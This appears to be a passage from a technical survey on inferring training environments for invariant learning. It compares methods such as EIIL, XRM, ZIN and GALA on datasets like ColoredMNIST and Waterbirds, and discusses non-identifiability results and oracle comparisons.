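Even when labelled validation data is used to select the reference model, its errors may not separate the intended groups. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and ordinary models do badly on comments that mention certain identity groups. Creager and colleagues split the comments by whether the reference model classified them correctly, and chose that model's settings by the worst-group validation accuracy of the final classifier. The selected reference model predicted the same class for every comment, so all of its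 errors were in the other class and the inferred environments were the class labels. Training GroupDRO on these environments improved worst-group accuracy over ERM, but the gain cannot have come from discovering the identity groups.

### Splitting by errors

*Just Train Twice* splits the training examples by whether a reference model misclassifies them, without searching for environments. It trains the reference model with ERM for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data). It then trains a second model with ordinary loss and no invariance penalty, giving every misclassified example the same larger weight. Creager and colleagues point out that choosing this weight requires validation data with group labels.

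In ColoredMNIST, too large a weight on the errors would make the second model learn to predict against the colour. Suppose the errors are exactly the 7,500 images whose colour disagrees with their label. With a weight of about 5.7, colour no longer helps predict the label. With a weight above 17, the opposite of colour predicts the weighted labels better than shape does.

Creager and colleagues saw a similar result when they tested Learning from Failure, a method that weights examples by their loss under a deliberately biased model. With its default setting, it scored 15.0% on the ColoredMNIST training images and 90.0% on the test images. The model had learned to predict the opposite of the label each colour usually had in training. This gave a higher test score than any shape predictor could achieve, but only because the link between colour and label is reversed in the test images.

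### When to stop training the reference model

On Waterbirds, a fully trained network makes no training errors, so errors can't be used to split the images into environments. The search in EIIL fails for the same reason. Every example's contribution is negative, so no division scores higher than putting all the images in one environment.

The errors are most useful early in training. After one pass through the data, Sagawa and colleagues' network still relied almost entirely on the background. Creager and colleagues also used a reference model trained for one epoch on Waterbirds, and EIIL worked less well when they trained that model for longer. They attribute this to the network learning easy features, such as background colour, first. Early stopping therefore relies on the order in which the network learns features, not on how well they predict the label, since the bird's shape would be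 the more reliable feature on this dataset.

Pezeshki and colleagues measured how the stopping time of the reference model affects an earlier method's results on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 79% when the reference model's training stopped at the best time and 68% without early stopping. Finding the best time required validation images with group labels.

Stopping too early can be a problem as well, because the reference model then makes many errors unrelated to the spurious feature. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this effect in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples whose spurious attribute agrees with the label, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the model's prediction departs from the attribute. If $\epsilon$ is the same in the majority and the minority, the share of minority examples among the errors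 is

$$P(\text{minority}\mid\text{error})=\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

On Waterbirds, $\rho$ is 0.95. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02, about 72% of the errors (roughly 235 of 326) are minority images. If $\epsilon$ is 0.10, the share falls to 32%, because a 10% error rate on the 4,555 majority images produces more errors than there are minority images.

The formula does not cover memorisation, which removes errors on the minority without adding errors elsewhere. The images still misclassified may all belong to the minority, but their number shrinks as memorisation continues. If only ten are left, the second model can memorise them and continue to rely on the background.

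Garg and colleagues repeatedly split the training examples by whether the classifier gets them right, and build these splits into the classifier rather than using them in a separate optimisation stage. Their neural classification tree starts with one output for each class. After a round of training, they split each class into an "easy" branch for examples the network classified correctly and a "hard" branch for the rest. They then train the network to predict the branch as well as the class, for up to three rounds. At test time, the predicted branch gives the class and indicates whether the image resembles the easy or the hard examples.

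After the first split on Waterbirds, the hard landbird branch contained 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird branch contained 74.4% of the waterbirds on land. The easy landbird branch contained 92.3% of the landbirds on land. If these rates hold on the training set, the hard landbird branch could contain up to 269 landbirds on land and 151 landbirds on water. A branch can therefore contain most of a minority group and still consist mainly of majority-group images. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that severe imbalance can cause this.

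### XRM

Pezeshki and colleagues designed XRM (cross-risk minimisation) to avoid the need for a precise stopping time. It trains two networks and changes the training labels as it goes to make both more biased.

1. Divide the training data at random into two halves, and train one network on each half.
2. At each training step, let each network predict the labels of the half it does not train on.
3. If such a prediction disagrees with the current label, replace the label with the predicted class, with a probability that grows with the network's confidence.
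4. Continue training on the changed labels, and repeat until training converges.
5. Put an example in one environment if either network misclassifies it, and in the other environment if both are right.

The two networks train on separate halves of the data, so each example gets at least one prediction from a network that did not train on it. This deals with memorisation, because memorising the waterbirds on land in one half does not help a network classify those in the other.

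Held-out predictions alone would not be enough. An ordinary network classifies roughly 60% of the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set correctly, so many minority images would still end up with the majority. Changing the labels is meant to prevent the networks from learning the bird's shape. If a network gives its predicted class a probability of $p$ and there are $n$ classes, the probability of changing the label to that class is

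$$\frac{n}{n-1}\left(p-\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With two classes, a prediction with confidence $p$ changes a label with probability $2p-1$. A prediction with 50% confidence never changes a label, which prevents random changes at the start of training. A prediction with 90% confidence changes the label 80% of the time.

For example, the second network, which relies on the background, might predict "landbird" with 90% confidence for a waterbird on land in the first half of the data. The label will probably change to "landbird", and the first network then trains on an image in which the background agrees with the label. After many such changes, training does less to make the first network learn what birds look like. Its predictions for the second half also rely more on the background, which leads to more label changes there.

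Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and an item of clothing in the bottom half. The clothing determined the label, while the digit agreed with the label in 99% of the training images. When they removed the digit, the outputs of an ordinary network still varied with the clothing. The outputs of an XRM network hardly varied, so the XRM network was relying almost entirely on the digit.

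To choose XRM's learning rate and other settings, Pezeshki and colleagues try ten random combinations and keep the one that has changed the most labels by the end of training. They discard runs in which the networks misclassify every example of a class. On Waterbirds, runs that changed more labels usually led to higher worst-group accuracy, and nearly all the changes were in the two minority groups. The number of changes levelled off during training, so the exact stopping time mattered less.

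Counting changed labels needs no environment labels, but it assumes that confident mistakes come from the spurious feature. A dataset with many mislabelled examples would also produce confident mistakes. In the image experiments, the two networks were linear classifiers on top of a frozen, pretrained network. This restriction may explain part of XRM's stability, since such classifiers are less able to learn new features than a full network.

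The rule in step 5 has to use the original labels. The short program printed with the paper instead applies it to the changed training labels, which the networks have learned to predict, so it would mark very few training examples as mistakes. The reported experiments therefore presumably used the original labels.

The same rule also works for validation examples, because neither network trains on them. EIIL's search has no equivalent for validation data. For GroupDRO, XRM combines the two environments with the class labels, which gives four groups in a two-class task.

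The environments XRM infers may not match the ones people recorded. When Pezeshki and colleagues applied it to the art, cartoon and sketch images in PACS, it put 96.6% of the houses in art paintings in one environment and all the sketched houses in the other. But it put every dog in the same environment, whatever the style, so the division provides no variation to learn from for dogs.

XRM depends more on how quickly a network learns a feature than on how well that feature predicts the label. Pezeshki and colleagues tested a version of ColoredMNIST in which shape agreed with the label 85% of the time and colour 75% of the time in the pooled training data. GroupDRO with XRM's environments reached 82% test accuracy, close to the 85% limit for shape. EIIL would probably struggle on such data, because a fully trained reference model would mostly rely on shape. However, XRM would also discard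 a quickly learned feature that happened to be invariant.

### Clustering representations

A reference model's internal representations can also show which images share a spurious feature. *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments* (Le, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) trains an ordinary network on ColoredMNIST, then uses $k$-means to sort the training images into eight clusters based on the values from the network's second-to-last layer.

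The clusters followed colour almost perfectly. On average, 99.99% of the images in a cluster had the same colour and 85.13% had the same label. If the clusters depended only on colour, the second figure would be about 85%, because colour agrees with the label in 85% of the images.

In each cluster, Le and colleagues treat the images with the less common label as the minority. In a cluster of red images, for example, these are the ones whose label usually goes with green. The first environment contains the minority images from all eight clusters, and the second contains the same images plus an equal number of majority images from each cluster.

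Colour therefore almost never agrees with the label in the first environment, and agrees about half the time in the second. The environments overlap and omit most of the majority images, so they do not partition the training data. If the clusters identify the minority correctly, training uses only about 15,000 of the 50,000 images.

IRM trained on these two environments reached 68.0% test accuracy, compared with 16.9% for ERM on the full training data. But ERM trained on the balanced environment alone reached 65.7%, so most of the improvement came from balancing the colours. The invariance penalty had a clearer effect when the colours were unbalanced. ERM trained on both environments learned to predict against the colour, and its accuracy changed steadily with the test correlation, while IRM's stayed nearly constant.

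Le and colleagues say their method places no requirements on the reference model. It avoids early stopping, but it still needs representations that cluster by the spurious feature. On ColoredMNIST, the ordinary network relies heavily on colour, so the experiment does not test what happens when the network has learned shape instead. Le and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and leave datasets with more classes or several spurious features to future work.

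Clustering can also fail on ColoredMNIST. Creager and colleagues tested GEORGE, an earlier method that clusters a reference model's outputs within each class and trains GroupDRO on the clusters. It scored 12.8% on the test set, no better than ERM. They suggest that this is because GEORGE assumes every group contains only one class. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the four true groups of label and colour also contain one class each, and GroupDRO should learn shape from them. The clusters may not have separated the colours.

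### Generating environments

Another approach creates environments by changing the inputs. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) introduces UAED, which learns a probability distribution over transformations of the data. On ColoredMNIST, the transformation sets how often colour disagrees with the label. At each training step, UAED draws five disagreement rates, creates an environment for each, and updates the distribution and then the network. A further term in the objective keeps the distribution close to a fixed starting distribution.

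The paper compares three ways of choosing environments for IRM. In every case, colour disagrees with the label in 90% of the test images.

| Rate at which colour disagrees with the label in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% (original environments) | 66.8% |
| 20% and 80% (chosen by hand) | 72.2% |
| Learned by UAED, averaging about 35% | 72.3% |

The results of 66.8% and 72.2% come from experiments on different images, so the difference between them is not evidence that one division of a dataset is better than another. In the original training set, colour does not match the label in 15% of images. No division of that set can produce environments with mismatch rates of 20% and 80%, since combining them would give a rate of at least 20%. If those two environments are the same size, colour also has no overall relation to the label, so using it would do little to reduce the training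 error that ERM minimises.

UAED has the same advantage, because it can create as many images with reversed colours as it needs. It does not infer which existing examples belong together. Someone has to know that colour may be spurious and provide a way to change it. Matymov and colleagues list this need to specify the transformations as a limitation. On ColoredMNIST, anyone with that knowledge could convert the images to greyscale, which gave Arjovsky and colleagues 73.0%.

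It is also unclear why UAED learns useful environments. Matymov and colleagues say that the learned distribution maximises the IRM penalty, but in their formula the distribution and the network both minimise it. Minimising the penalty would favour environments that do not expose colour. When they removed the term that keeps the distribution near its starting point, the average disagreement rate fell from 35% to 20% and accuracy fell to 67.5%. The choice of starting distribution may therefore account for much of the result.

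The improvement was larger on rotated digits, where IRM scored 65.8% in the worst case and UAED 94.2%. IRM trained only on digits rotated by 0° and 90°, while UAED learned to use all five test rotations about equally often in training. UAED's score therefore does not measure performance in an unfamiliar environment.

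## Why inferring environments requires an assumption

EIIL and XRM succeed on ColoredMNIST because they treat colour, the feature that a network learns most easily, as the spurious one. Nothing in the pooled images and labels shows that this choice is correct. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with two datasets that are identical once the environment labels are removed, even though the invariant feature is shape in one and colour in the other.

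### Two processes that produce the same data

The example has a label $Y$ and two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each equal to 0 or 1. In ColoredMNIST, $X_1$ would be the label that the digit's shape indicates and $X_2$ the label that its colour indicates.

The first process is the one ColoredMNIST uses. Its invariant feature, $X_1$, is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label copies it with probability 75%. $X_2$ then copies the label with probability 80% in one environment and 90% in the other.

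In the second process, $X_2$ is the invariant feature. It is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label copies it with probability 85%. $X_1$ then copies the label with probability 80% in one environment and 70% in the other.

The share of each kind of example is the product of the probabilities. For example, both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of examples in the first environment of the first process. The last column is the average of the two environments, which are equal in size.

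| Features that match the label | First process, 80% | First process, 90% | Second process, 80% | Second process, 70% | Pooled data, either process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Only $X_1$ | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Only $X_2$ | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

A method that receives only inputs and labels gets the same distribution from both processes, so it has no basis for learning different predictors, however much data it has. If the spurious feature matches the label 10% of the time at test, a predictor that follows $X_1$ is 75% accurate under the first process and 10% accurate under the second. A predictor that follows $X_2$ is 10% accurate under the first and 85% under the second. Choosing between the features at random whenever they conflict gives 42.5%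 and 47.5%, which is worse than ignoring both features and guessing the label.

IRM can identify the right feature in both cases if it is given the true division into environments. In the first process, the IRMv1 penalty is lower for $X_1$ than for $X_2$, just as it is lower for shape than for colour in ColoredMNIST. In the second, the predictor based on $X_1$ is 75% confident but right 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, which gives a penalty of about 0.006, while the penalty for $X_2$ is zero.

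Since the pooled distributions are identical, one could also sort the ColoredMNIST images into the wrong environments, those of the second process, and IRM would then favour colour. Finding a division in which some feature is stable therefore doesn't show that the feature is invariant.

### The general result

Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues extends the example to any pooled dataset with spurious features. Every such dataset has another possible causal explanation that produces exactly the same data, but in which at least one of the spurious features is invariant.

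The precise version assumes that the label comes from $Y=g_v(X_v,\epsilon_v)$, where the noise $\epsilon_v$ is independent of the invariant features $X_v$. The learner sees an input $X=q(X_v,X_s)$ that combines $X_v$ with the spurious features $X_s$ without losing information. Invariant features are defined as the direct causes of the label. If $P(X,Y)$ is the pooled distribution of several environments and $P(X_s,Y)\neq 0$, there are alternative features $X_v'$ and $X_s'$ such that:

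- $X_v'\neq X_v$ and $X_v'\cap X_s\neq\emptyset$, so the new "invariant" set includes something spurious;
- $X_v'$ and $X_s'$, together with some noise variables, generate the same $P(X,Y)$.

The condition $P(X_s,Y)\neq 0$ is presumably meant to ensure that the spurious features carry some information about the label.

With a single invariant feature, the proof relies on the chain rule of probability:

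$$P(X_v,X_s,Y)=P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s).$$

The right-hand side describes a process that generates $X_s$ first, then the label from $X_s$ and fresh noise, and finally $X_v$, so $X_s$ is the direct cause of the label. If there are several invariant features, the proof replaces one of them with the spurious features and keeps the rest.

The alternative explanation need not be plausible. For Waterbirds, the alternative could be that the background determines the bird's species. Anyone who knows how Sagawa and colleagues made the images can reject this, but that knowledge does not come from the images and labels.

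Pezeshki and colleagues accept that this limit applies to XRM. Useful environments must meet the first of Huang and colleagues' two conditions, which concerns invariant features. Checking that condition requires knowing the invariant features, which the method is meant to find.

### ColoredMNIST and its mirror image

Lin and colleagues turned the second process into an image dataset called MCOLOR, where colour is invariant and shape is spurious. The table compares results on the two datasets. The first row shows ERM trained on the invariant feature alone. LfF stands for Learning from Failure.

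| Method | True division given | ColoredMNIST, training | ColoredMNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | No | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| ERM | No | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| LfF | No | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |

Only IRM did well on both ColoredMNIST and MCOLOR. EIIL succeeded on ColoredMNIST and failed on MCOLOR for the same reason. Its reference model relied on colour, so the inferred environments made shape look stable.

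Each of the three methods without the true division seems to have learned nearly the same predictor on both datasets. Its training accuracy barely differs between them, and its test accuracy on ColoredMNIST roughly predicts its test accuracy on MCOLOR. If a network follows shape rather than colour in a fraction $t$ of the cases where the two conflict, its expected test accuracy is $10+65t$ percent on ColoredMNIST and $85-75t$ percent on MCOLOR. ERM's 14.5% on ColoredMNIST implies that $t$ is about 0.07, which predicts 79.8% on MCOLOR, and the actual figure was 80.1%. For EIIL, the same calculation predicts 19.0%, and the actual figure was 17.8%.

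Pezeshki and colleagues extended the comparison to four versions of ColoredMNIST, training GroupDRO on XRM's environments. The first and last rows have identical pooled training distributions, as do the middle two.

| Invariant feature | How often it matches the label | How often the spurious feature matches in training | ERM | XRM | Best possible with the invariant feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
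| Shape (ColoredMNIST) | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Colour (MCOLOR) | 85% | 75% | 85% | 57% | 85% |

XRM did better when the invariant feature was shape, which is harder to learn, and ERM did better when it was colour. This was true regardless of which feature predicted the label better in training. Someone with only the pooled data would not know which method to use.

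The exact scores are harder to explain. By the same calculation as before, an ERM network that scores 37% on ColoredMNIST should score about 54% on MCOLOR, not the reported 85%. The two experiments must have differed in something other than the pooled training distribution, perhaps the training settings chosen for each dataset.

### When the spurious feature is not learned first

Most discovery methods assume that a network learns the spurious feature first. MCOLOR violates this assumption because colour is the invariant feature and the network learns it first. The assumption can also fail in less extreme cases, where the network learns both features at about the same time.

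Lin and colleagues simulated data in which the reliability of the spurious feature changed halfway through the period. The table gives the worst accuracy across four test environments, where the spurious feature predicted the label correctly in 10% to 99.9% of cases.

| Reliability of the invariant feature | Reliability of the spurious feature in training | ERM | EIIL | IRM with true environments |
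|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.9%, then 90% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 65.3% |
| 90% | 99.9%, then 70% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.5% |

In the first case, the spurious feature was the better predictor in the pooled data, and EIIL came close to IRM. In the second, the invariant feature was the better predictor, at 90% compared with about 85% for the spurious feature. The reference model probably relied on both features, and EIIL did much worse than ERM.

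*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) tested the assumption with features whose difficulty could be controlled. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. One set of positions determines a core feature, which determines the label and corresponds to the invariant feature here. A separate set determines a spurious feature that matches the label with probability $\lambda$.

In one version, each feature was a parity, the product of the values in its positions. The spurious parity used 4 positions and the core parity 10, with $\lambda=0.9$. The network learned the spurious feature well before the core feature, and in the period between, its errors identified the minority.

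In their theory for parities, the spurious feature is learned first only if it is sufficiently simpler than the core feature. At the start of training, the gradient towards the spurious feature is proportional to $\lambda-\tfrac12$ and the gradient towards the core feature to $\tfrac12$. Both gradients also shrink rapidly as the number of positions grows. If the two features were equally complex and $\lambda=0.9$, the core feature would therefore have the stronger gradient, at 0.5 to 0.4.

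In the other version, both features are "staircase" functions, which a network learns piece by piece, starting with the simplest part. The two learning phases overlapped, so the network was never at a stage where it had learned only the spurious feature. Qiu and colleagues then measured how well Just Train Twice and SPARE, another method that relies on early learning, identified the minority. They used the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples in both the inferred and the true minority divided by the number in either. If each group contains 100 examples and they share 60, the score is 60/140, or about 0.43.

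The best score stayed below 0.5 on the staircase data and on a difficult set of paired images. Giving the inferred minority more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. Both methods identified the minority well on the parity data and on other datasets with a much simpler spurious feature. Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks also have much simpler spurious features, so good results on them provide little evidence about harder cases.

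The order of learning also depends on the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports an experiment on images that combine an MNIST digit with a CIFAR photograph. A network with ReLUs, the standard activation function, relied entirely on the digit and scored no better than chance when tested on the photograph. Changing the activation function could make the network rely on either part. A discovery method could therefore infer different environments from the same dataset, depending on the network it uses.

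### Using time, location and other recorded variables

Many datasets contain more than inputs and labels. A photograph may come with a time and a location, for example. Lin and colleagues designed their method, ZIN, to infer environments from such an auxiliary variable $Z$. A small network $\rho$ takes $Z$ and assigns each example a share in each of $K$ environments. The full problem is

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi)-R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big].$$

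Here $\Phi$ is the representation, $\omega$ is the shared classifier and $\omega_k$ is a classifier for environment $k$ alone. The bracket measures how much a separate classifier would lower the loss in that environment. ZIN searches over $\rho$ for a division that makes this difference large, while training $\Phi$ to make it small by discarding unstable features. In practice, ZIN replaces the bracket with a squared gradient, as in IRMv1. It searches for the division while training an ordinary model, then fixes the division and trains with the penalty.

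ZIN relies on two conditions, where $H$ is conditional entropy and $X_s^k$ is any one of the spurious features:

1. $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$ for every possible $\rho$.
2. For each $X_s^k$, some $\rho$ and some constant $C>0$ satisfy $H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\geq C$.

These conditions resemble those that Huang and colleagues used for a fixed division, but the first must now hold for every division that $Z$ allows, because the search could choose any of them. The first condition holds if $Z$ provides no information about the label beyond what the invariant features provide. Using a direct cause or effect of the label as $Z$ would violate it.

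Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN selects exactly the invariant features when both conditions hold, given a suitable penalty weight and some technical assumptions, such as that every feature adds information about the label that the others lack. They also prove that both conditions are necessary. If the first fails, ZIN can discard an invariant feature, and if the second fails, it can keep a spurious one. The main proof covers choosing among separately recorded features, and an extension covers linear mixtures. The guarantee does not cover general non-linear representations, such as those of an image network.

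The first condition fails whenever $\rho$ can depend on the label or can assign each example to an environment separately. EIIL does the latter, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. EIIL can still succeed because it searches against a fixed reference model, but its success depends on what that model has learned.

In a simulation, Lin and colleagues gave $\rho$ different inputs. Each example had two map coordinates, and the reliability of the spurious feature varied along only one of them. The table gives the mean and worst accuracy over the test environments.

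| Input to $\rho$ | Condition violated | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | None | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| The relevant coordinate | None | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| The other coordinate | Second | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| The features $X$ | First | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| The features and the label | First | 71.1% | 58.9% |

With the irrelevant coordinate, ZIN did about as well as ERM, whose worst accuracy was 16.6%. With the features and the label, it did about as well as EIIL, at 58.7%. IRM reached only 70.0% with the four true regions of the map. Some of these regions had the same correlation, and Lin and colleagues suggest that ZIN benefited from merging them. In the two simulations with a change over time, ZIN used time as $Z$, and its worst accuracy was within one percentage point of IRM's.

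The results on real data are more mixed. In one task, models trained on satellite data from outside Africa had to classify land cover in Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% using location and 62.5% using climate variables, compared with 64.8% for EIIL and 58.3% for ERM. Climate helps predict land cover directly, so it probably violates the first condition.

On CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, with gender as the spurious attribute. ZIN's worst test accuracy rose from 47.6% with one auxiliary annotation to 67.3% with seven, while IRM with the gender labels reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations was high cheekbones, which smiling probably affects, so some of the improvement may come from a variable that does not meet the conditions.

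*Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) uses time without dividing it into environments. It requires $\mathbb{E}[t\mid\Phi(x)]=\mathbb{E}[t\mid\Phi(x),y]$, which means the label $y$ must not help predict the time $t$ once the representation $\Phi(x)$ is known. This avoids estimating the average label separately for each time, which is unreliable when there are few examples per time.

Choosing a suitable $Z$ still requires knowledge of how the data arose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce this requirement in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*. Their method, TIVA, searches the inputs for features that are independent of the label but related to the spurious features. Independence from the label is much easier to check than ZIN's first condition.

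The argument assumes faithfulness, which means that variables linked in the causal graph do not appear independent because their effects happen to cancel. Under this assumption, a feature that is independent of the label cannot be an effect of it. Features that are not effects of the label add no information about it once the label's direct causes are known, so a feature that is independent of the label meets ZIN's first condition.

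This works for selecting recorded features, but not for every combination of them. In the two-bit ColoredMNIST problem, shape and colour agree in 67.5% of the images with each label, so their agreement is independent of the label. But shape predicts the label correctly in 94% of the images where they agree and 35% of those where they conflict, so dividing the data by agreement would make shape look unstable. A learned representation could contain such combinations, so independence from the label would not be enough on its own.

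### The same problem in graph data

In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023; not the team that designed SCILL) found the same limit for models that classify graphs, such as molecules represented by atoms and bonds. In their basic example, each graph has an invariant piece and a spurious piece. The invariant piece indicates the wrong label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment, while the spurious piece does so with a probability $\beta_e$ that varies between environments.

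Suppose the invariant feature disagrees with the label with probability $\alpha = 0.2$, and the spurious feature does so with probability $\beta_e = 0.1$ in one environment and $0.3$ in another of the same size. In the pooled data, each feature is wrong 20% of the time, so swapping their roles leaves the distribution unchanged. Any algorithm that sees only the pooled data must fail to identify the invariant feature in at least one of the two cases.

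Generating new environments does not avoid the problem. Some methods combine the apparently invariant piece of one graph with the apparently spurious piece of another and keep the first graph's label. If a method mistakes one piece for the other, the new graphs preserve the spurious correlation, and the truly invariant piece is no longer related to the label.

Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions that they say make learning possible. The first, variation sufficiency, is that each spurious feature's relation to the label differs between at least two training environments, while the invariant features' relation to the label stays the same. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) similarly concludes, in a more general setting, that recovering the invariant features is statistically impossible when the environments are not diverse enough.

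The second assumption, variation consistency, is that the same feature is more strongly related to the label in every environment. This excludes the example with equal error rates. It doesn't appear to resolve the counterexample by Lin and colleagues, although Chen and colleagues say it does. Colour is more reliable than shape in both environments of the first process (80% and 90%, compared with 75%) and in both environments of the second (85%, compared with 80% and 70%). Both processes therefore satisfy both assumptions and still produce the same pooled data. To tell them apart, one would also need to know whether the stronger feature is the spurious one.

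The GALA method splits the graphs by whether an assistant model classifies them correctly. It then looks for the piece that graphs with the same label have most in common across the two sets. The theorem behind it also requires that the split separate the spurious pieces and that the size of the invariant piece be known. The table gives test accuracy on four artificial three-class datasets.

| Strength of the invariant and spurious correlations | ERM | EIIL | GALA | Oracle |
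|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 77.3% | 77.0% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 75.7% | 74.3% | 83.7% | 85.4% |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 51.4% | 51.5% | 76.4% | 84.3% |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 42.7% | 39.7% | 72.5% | 78.4% |

GALA learned to use the stronger correlation in the first two datasets and the weaker one in the last two, so the strength of the correlations cannot have determined which one it used. It must have relied on other information, which could have come from the assumed size of the invariant piece, a difference in how easily the network learns the two kinds of piece, or the choice of training settings.

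## What a comparison with ground-truth labels can show

A discovery method can fail because it assumes the wrong feature is spurious, as EIIL did on MCOLOR. It can also find a good division of the data and still score badly because the optimiser, the training method that uses the division, is poor. Researchers supply ground-truth labels to distinguish these causes.

### The argument for supplying true labels

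Final scores alone cannot show how much of a method's performance comes from the way it divides the data and how much from the way it trains on that division. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang et al., 2023) tests EIIL and Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and reports worst-group accuracies of 83.5% and 83.1%. EIIL searches for two environments and trains GroupDRO on them, while Just Train Twice repeats the misclassified examples in ordinary training. The two methods might be equally good at both stages, or one might have the better division and the other the better optimiser.

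The argument for true labels has three steps:

1. The final score depends on the division and the optimiser.
2. Giving every optimiser the same true division removes any difference in the division.
3. The remaining differences in score come from the optimisers.

The same reasoning splits one method's score into parts. Write $A(d,o)$ for the accuracy of optimiser $o$ on division $d$, $d^*$ for the true division, $\hat d$ for the inferred one, and $C$ for the highest accuracy that the invariant features allow. Then

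$$C-A(\hat d,o)=\big[C-A(d^*,o)\big]+\big[A(d^*,o)-A(\hat d,o)\big].$$

The first bracket is the loss with true labels, and the second is the further loss when the labels are inferred. The equation is always true because $A(d^*,o)$ cancels. But the first bracket measures the optimiser's quality only if nothing else lowers the score.

Step 1 leaves out the network, its pretraining and the training settings, which can matter a lot. Four papers report worst-group accuracy for GroupDRO trained with the true groups of Waterbirds: 84.6% (Creager and colleagues), 85.7% (Joshi and colleagues), 86.5% (Pezeshki and colleagues) and 91.4% (the best result from Sagawa and colleagues). The scores span 6.8 percentage points even though the labels and the optimiser were nominally the same, so an oracle score copied from another paper is a poor standard of comparison.

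Even with the settings held fixed, each kind of experiment supports a different claim:

| What the experiment compares | Claim that the result can support |
|---|---|
| Several optimisers, all with the same true labels | One optimiser makes better use of those labels |
| One optimiser with true and with inferred labels | Inferring the labels costs that optimiser a certain amount of accuracy |
| One optimiser with inferred and with random labels | The inferred labels contain useful information |
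| Complete methods, each with its own inference and optimiser | One complete method scores higher than another |
| Every optimiser with every source of labels | The best optimiser does, or does not, depend on the source of the labels |

### EIIL compared with its oracles

Creager and colleagues compared true and inferred labels on three datasets, using the same type of optimiser for both. The table gives test accuracy for ColoredMNIST and worst-group accuracy for the other two. The ceiling $C$ is 75% on ColoredMNIST but unknown for the others, so the table uses 100% for them.

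| Dataset | Optimiser | ERM | True labels | Inferred labels | Loss with true labels | Further loss with inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | IRM | 13.8% | 65.5% | 68.4% | 9.5 | −2.9 |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 60.3% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 15.4 | 5.9 |
| CivilComments | GroupDRO | 61.6% | 69.8% | 67.0% | 30.2 | 2.8 |

Waterbirds is the clearest case. GroupDRO used the same settings with true and inferred labels, and trained for 300 epochs without early stopping. The true labels raised worst-group accuracy by 24.3 points over ERM and the inferred ones by 18.4, about three quarters as much. The 5.9-point difference is a reasonable estimate of how much accuracy GroupDRO lost by using inferred labels in this setup. The remaining 15.4 points between the true-label result and perfect accuracy are harder to attribute to a single cause, because some birds may be difficult to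 identify against any background, and only 56 training images show waterbirds on land.

On CivilComments, the split between the two losses is weak evidence about discovery, because EIIL's environments were just the class labels. The oracle's labels were also crude, dividing comments only by whether they mentioned any of eight identity groups. Creager and colleagues tried a finer division using all 256 combinations of the eight labels, but found no significant improvement. The 2.8 points therefore measure the difference between using class labels and using a coarse identity label as environments. That difference is also close to the reported variation of 2.4 points in each score.

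### Why an oracle is not an upper bound

On ColoredMNIST, IRM did better with inferred environments than with the true ones, probably because EIIL's division is close to the majority/minority split and exposes colour more strongly. The training settings are probably not the reason for EIIL's better result, because Creager and colleagues took them from the original IRM experiment, where they had been selected for the true environments.

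The lead is small. The scores varied by 2.3 and 2.7 points, and when Lin and colleagues ran the same comparison, EIIL led by only 0.8 points. Mishra and Liu's regrouping of CBMNIST is stronger evidence that accurate environments can be worse for IRM than other divisions of the same images.

An oracle's score is therefore not necessarily the highest that an optimiser can reach. Of the 9.5 points that IRM lost with true labels, about 2.0 probably reflect the difficulty of reading the digits, since a network trained on greyscale images scored 73.0% in the original experiment. IRM recovered another 2.9 with EIIL's division, which suggests that the weakness of the true environments caused that part of the loss. The remaining 4.6 could come from the optimiser or from errors in EIIL's division.

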